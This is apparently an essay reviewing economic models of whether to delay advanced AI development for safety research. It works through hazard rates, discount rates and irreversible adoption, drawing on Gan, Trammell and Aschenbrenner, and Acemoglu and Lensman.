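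A regulator in the model limits the hazard to 4.9 percent a month and allows a delay of at most 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch up. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times that limit. Under Gan's main policy, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only 12.5 percent of it and safety research gets the rest. The risk falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services, including all the value from the first two years.

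Comparing a 75 percent risk at full speed with an 8 percent risk under the policy understates the policy's benefit. The 75 percent is based on Gan's central figure for the productivity of safety research, but the 8 percent applies if research is only 69 percent as productive. At the central figure, the policy would leave a risk of 2 percent. If research were less productive, the risk at full speed would be higher than 75 percent.

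Gan does not convert lost services into world welfare. If AI services provided everything people value, losing 13 percent of them for five years would equal about 0.65 years of welfare, so this is an upper limit on the loss from the policy. If loss of control is as bad as extinction, cutting its probability by 67 percentage points is worth 27 years to people who count only present lives. The discount rate on welfare would have to be around 100 percent a year to reverse the decision.

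Many forecasters put the risk much lower than 75 percent. Gan repeated part of the analysis for starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, scaling all hazards down in proportion. The next table shows the main policy with the same scaling and adds a starting risk of 1 percent.

| Risk at full speed | Risk with pacing | Worth of the cut if W is 40 | Worth of the cut if W is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8% | 27 years | 670 years |
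| 25% | 1.7% | 9.3 years | 233 years |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.8 years | 94 years |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.9 years | 47 years |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.4 years | 9.4 years |

The answer depends on W only in the last row, because 0.65 years lies between 0.4 and 9.4. With the loss from delay at its upper limit, the rate begins to matter when pacing cuts the risk by less than 1.6 percentage points, which corresponds to a starting risk of about 1.7 percent. If AI services provide a tenth of welfare, these thresholds are about 0.16 percentage points and 0.2 percent. They would be higher if the delay also held back major medical advances, or if people could still live fairly well after losing control of AI.

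Customers also lose more from pacing when takeoff is slower. If the full-speed path takes 36 months, they lose 43 percent of five-year services under the same policy, and the break-even cut rises to 5.4 points. Regulators can use a version with smaller losses if they can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as the central figure. Under this version, in the 18-month case, the company spends 7.5 months on safety first, customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year services, and the remaining risk is about 8 percent.

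The productivity of safety research matters far more than the discount rate. If that productivity is less than 57 percent of the central figure, no policy can stay within the limits on both danger and delay. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by restricting its computing power raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points. The early model is fairly safe, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

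### When standing still is dangerous

If a delay raises the total risk, no discount rate can justify it on grounds of safety, and a lower rate makes it look worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this is often true of slowing technology in general. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard is the sum, over all levels, of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time people spend there:

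total hazard = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each level of technology. If humanity needs 50 more years of progress to reach lasting safety and faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year until then, the total risk is about 5 percent. At half the speed, it is almost 10 percent, and if progress stops forever, extinction is eventually certain. If no level of technology is ever safe enough, humanity cannot survive indefinitely at any speed of progress.

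Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that can give up consumption for safety. In their example, people consume a fraction x of potential consumption A, and the hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β greater than α. If technology doubles A and people halve x, they consume as much as before, but the hazard falls to 2^(α − β) times its earlier level. As in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, people choose more safety as they grow richer, so the hazard can rise at first and fall later, even though each new technology is dangerous in itself. Faster progress tends to lower the total risk in this model, whatever the government's discount rate.

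In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth gives people more consumption and less risk.

This result changes the thresholds for delaying AI. Suppose other dangers threaten extinction at 0.1 percent a year and a successful launch would end them, as in Binder's model. Each year of delay then adds 0.1 points of risk, and the condition becomes Δ > c/W + 0.1 points. If c is 10 percent, people who count only present lives need a 0.35-point cut in AI risk to justify delay, and people who expect a future of 10,000 years need a 0.101-point cut. These thresholds differ by a factor of 3.5, compared with 250 in the first table. The choice of rate therefore matters much less if delay leaves people exposed to other dangers, because even those who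 care most about the far future need delay to cut AI risk by more than the risk that waiting adds.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, draws a stronger conclusion, that pausing only increases exposure to dangers that already exist. Neither version of the paper supports this for AI. The paper's result for technology in general holds only if all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve only as time passes, so they do not keep up when dangerous technology accelerates, and speeding up reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. AI could fit this example if safety research takes a fixed number of years.

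Critics raised the same worry about Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth would give researchers more time. The reader also cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that work on unsafe AI is easier to split among many people and gains more from extra computing power.

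Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is less clear for transition risks, which may include the arrival of superintelligence. If every step to a new technology carries a fixed risk, taking the steps sooner doesn't change the total risk. If the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, going faster increases the total. In either case, stopping forever avoids the risk of the remaining steps. Their argument is therefore a strong one against halting all technology for good, but a much weaker one against delaying one AI system by a year while safety research continues.

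*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets a more demanding test for speeding up science. Advancing science by a year also brings dangerous technology a year sooner, which adds a year of exposure. For the total risk to fall, faster science must permanently cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent. This figure is almost the same whether the yearly risk is 0.00016 percent, as expert forecasters estimated, or 0.00385 percent, as specialists estimated.

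### When people cannot take the technology back

A decision to adopt AI may also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

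In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, and if it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average. If no harm has appeared after 20 years, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years it falls to about 3 percent. After a disaster, half of the sectors that had adopted the technology would be unable to abandon it and would suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output. A sector should adopt when the extra output this year exceeds the product of the yearly chance of disaster, the chance of being stuck with the technology, and the present value of the loss. The safest sectors adopt first, and the rest follow slowly and then faster.

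Acemoglu and Lensman discount at 4 percent. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows along with the technology. The present value of a permanent loss that grows at rate g is proportional to 1/(ρ − g), where ρ is the discount rate. That factor is 71 years in the first case and 500 in the second, so the benefits given up by waiting are small compared with the loss.

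This result depends heavily on the discount rate. Putting other rates into their formula, with everything else unchanged, gives these times to full adoption.

| Discount rate | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 43 years | 59 years |
| 5% | 36 years | 32 years |
| 7% | 28 years | 20 years |

At a discount rate of 5 percent or more, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The rate has such a large effect because adoption is decided sector by sector and the chance of disaster shrinks gradually, so the gain and the expected loss are always nearly equal for some sector.

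Acemoglu and Lensman consider disasters such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, which destroy output but leave people alive. A discount rate for goods suits these disasters better than it suits extinction. They also assume that people learn about the dangers at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If use instead reveals problems that testing misses, adopting it early in a few sectors that can easily switch back would be worthwhile even at a discount rate of 4 percent. Private companies are likely to adopt the technology too fast in any case, because they bear only part of the damage.
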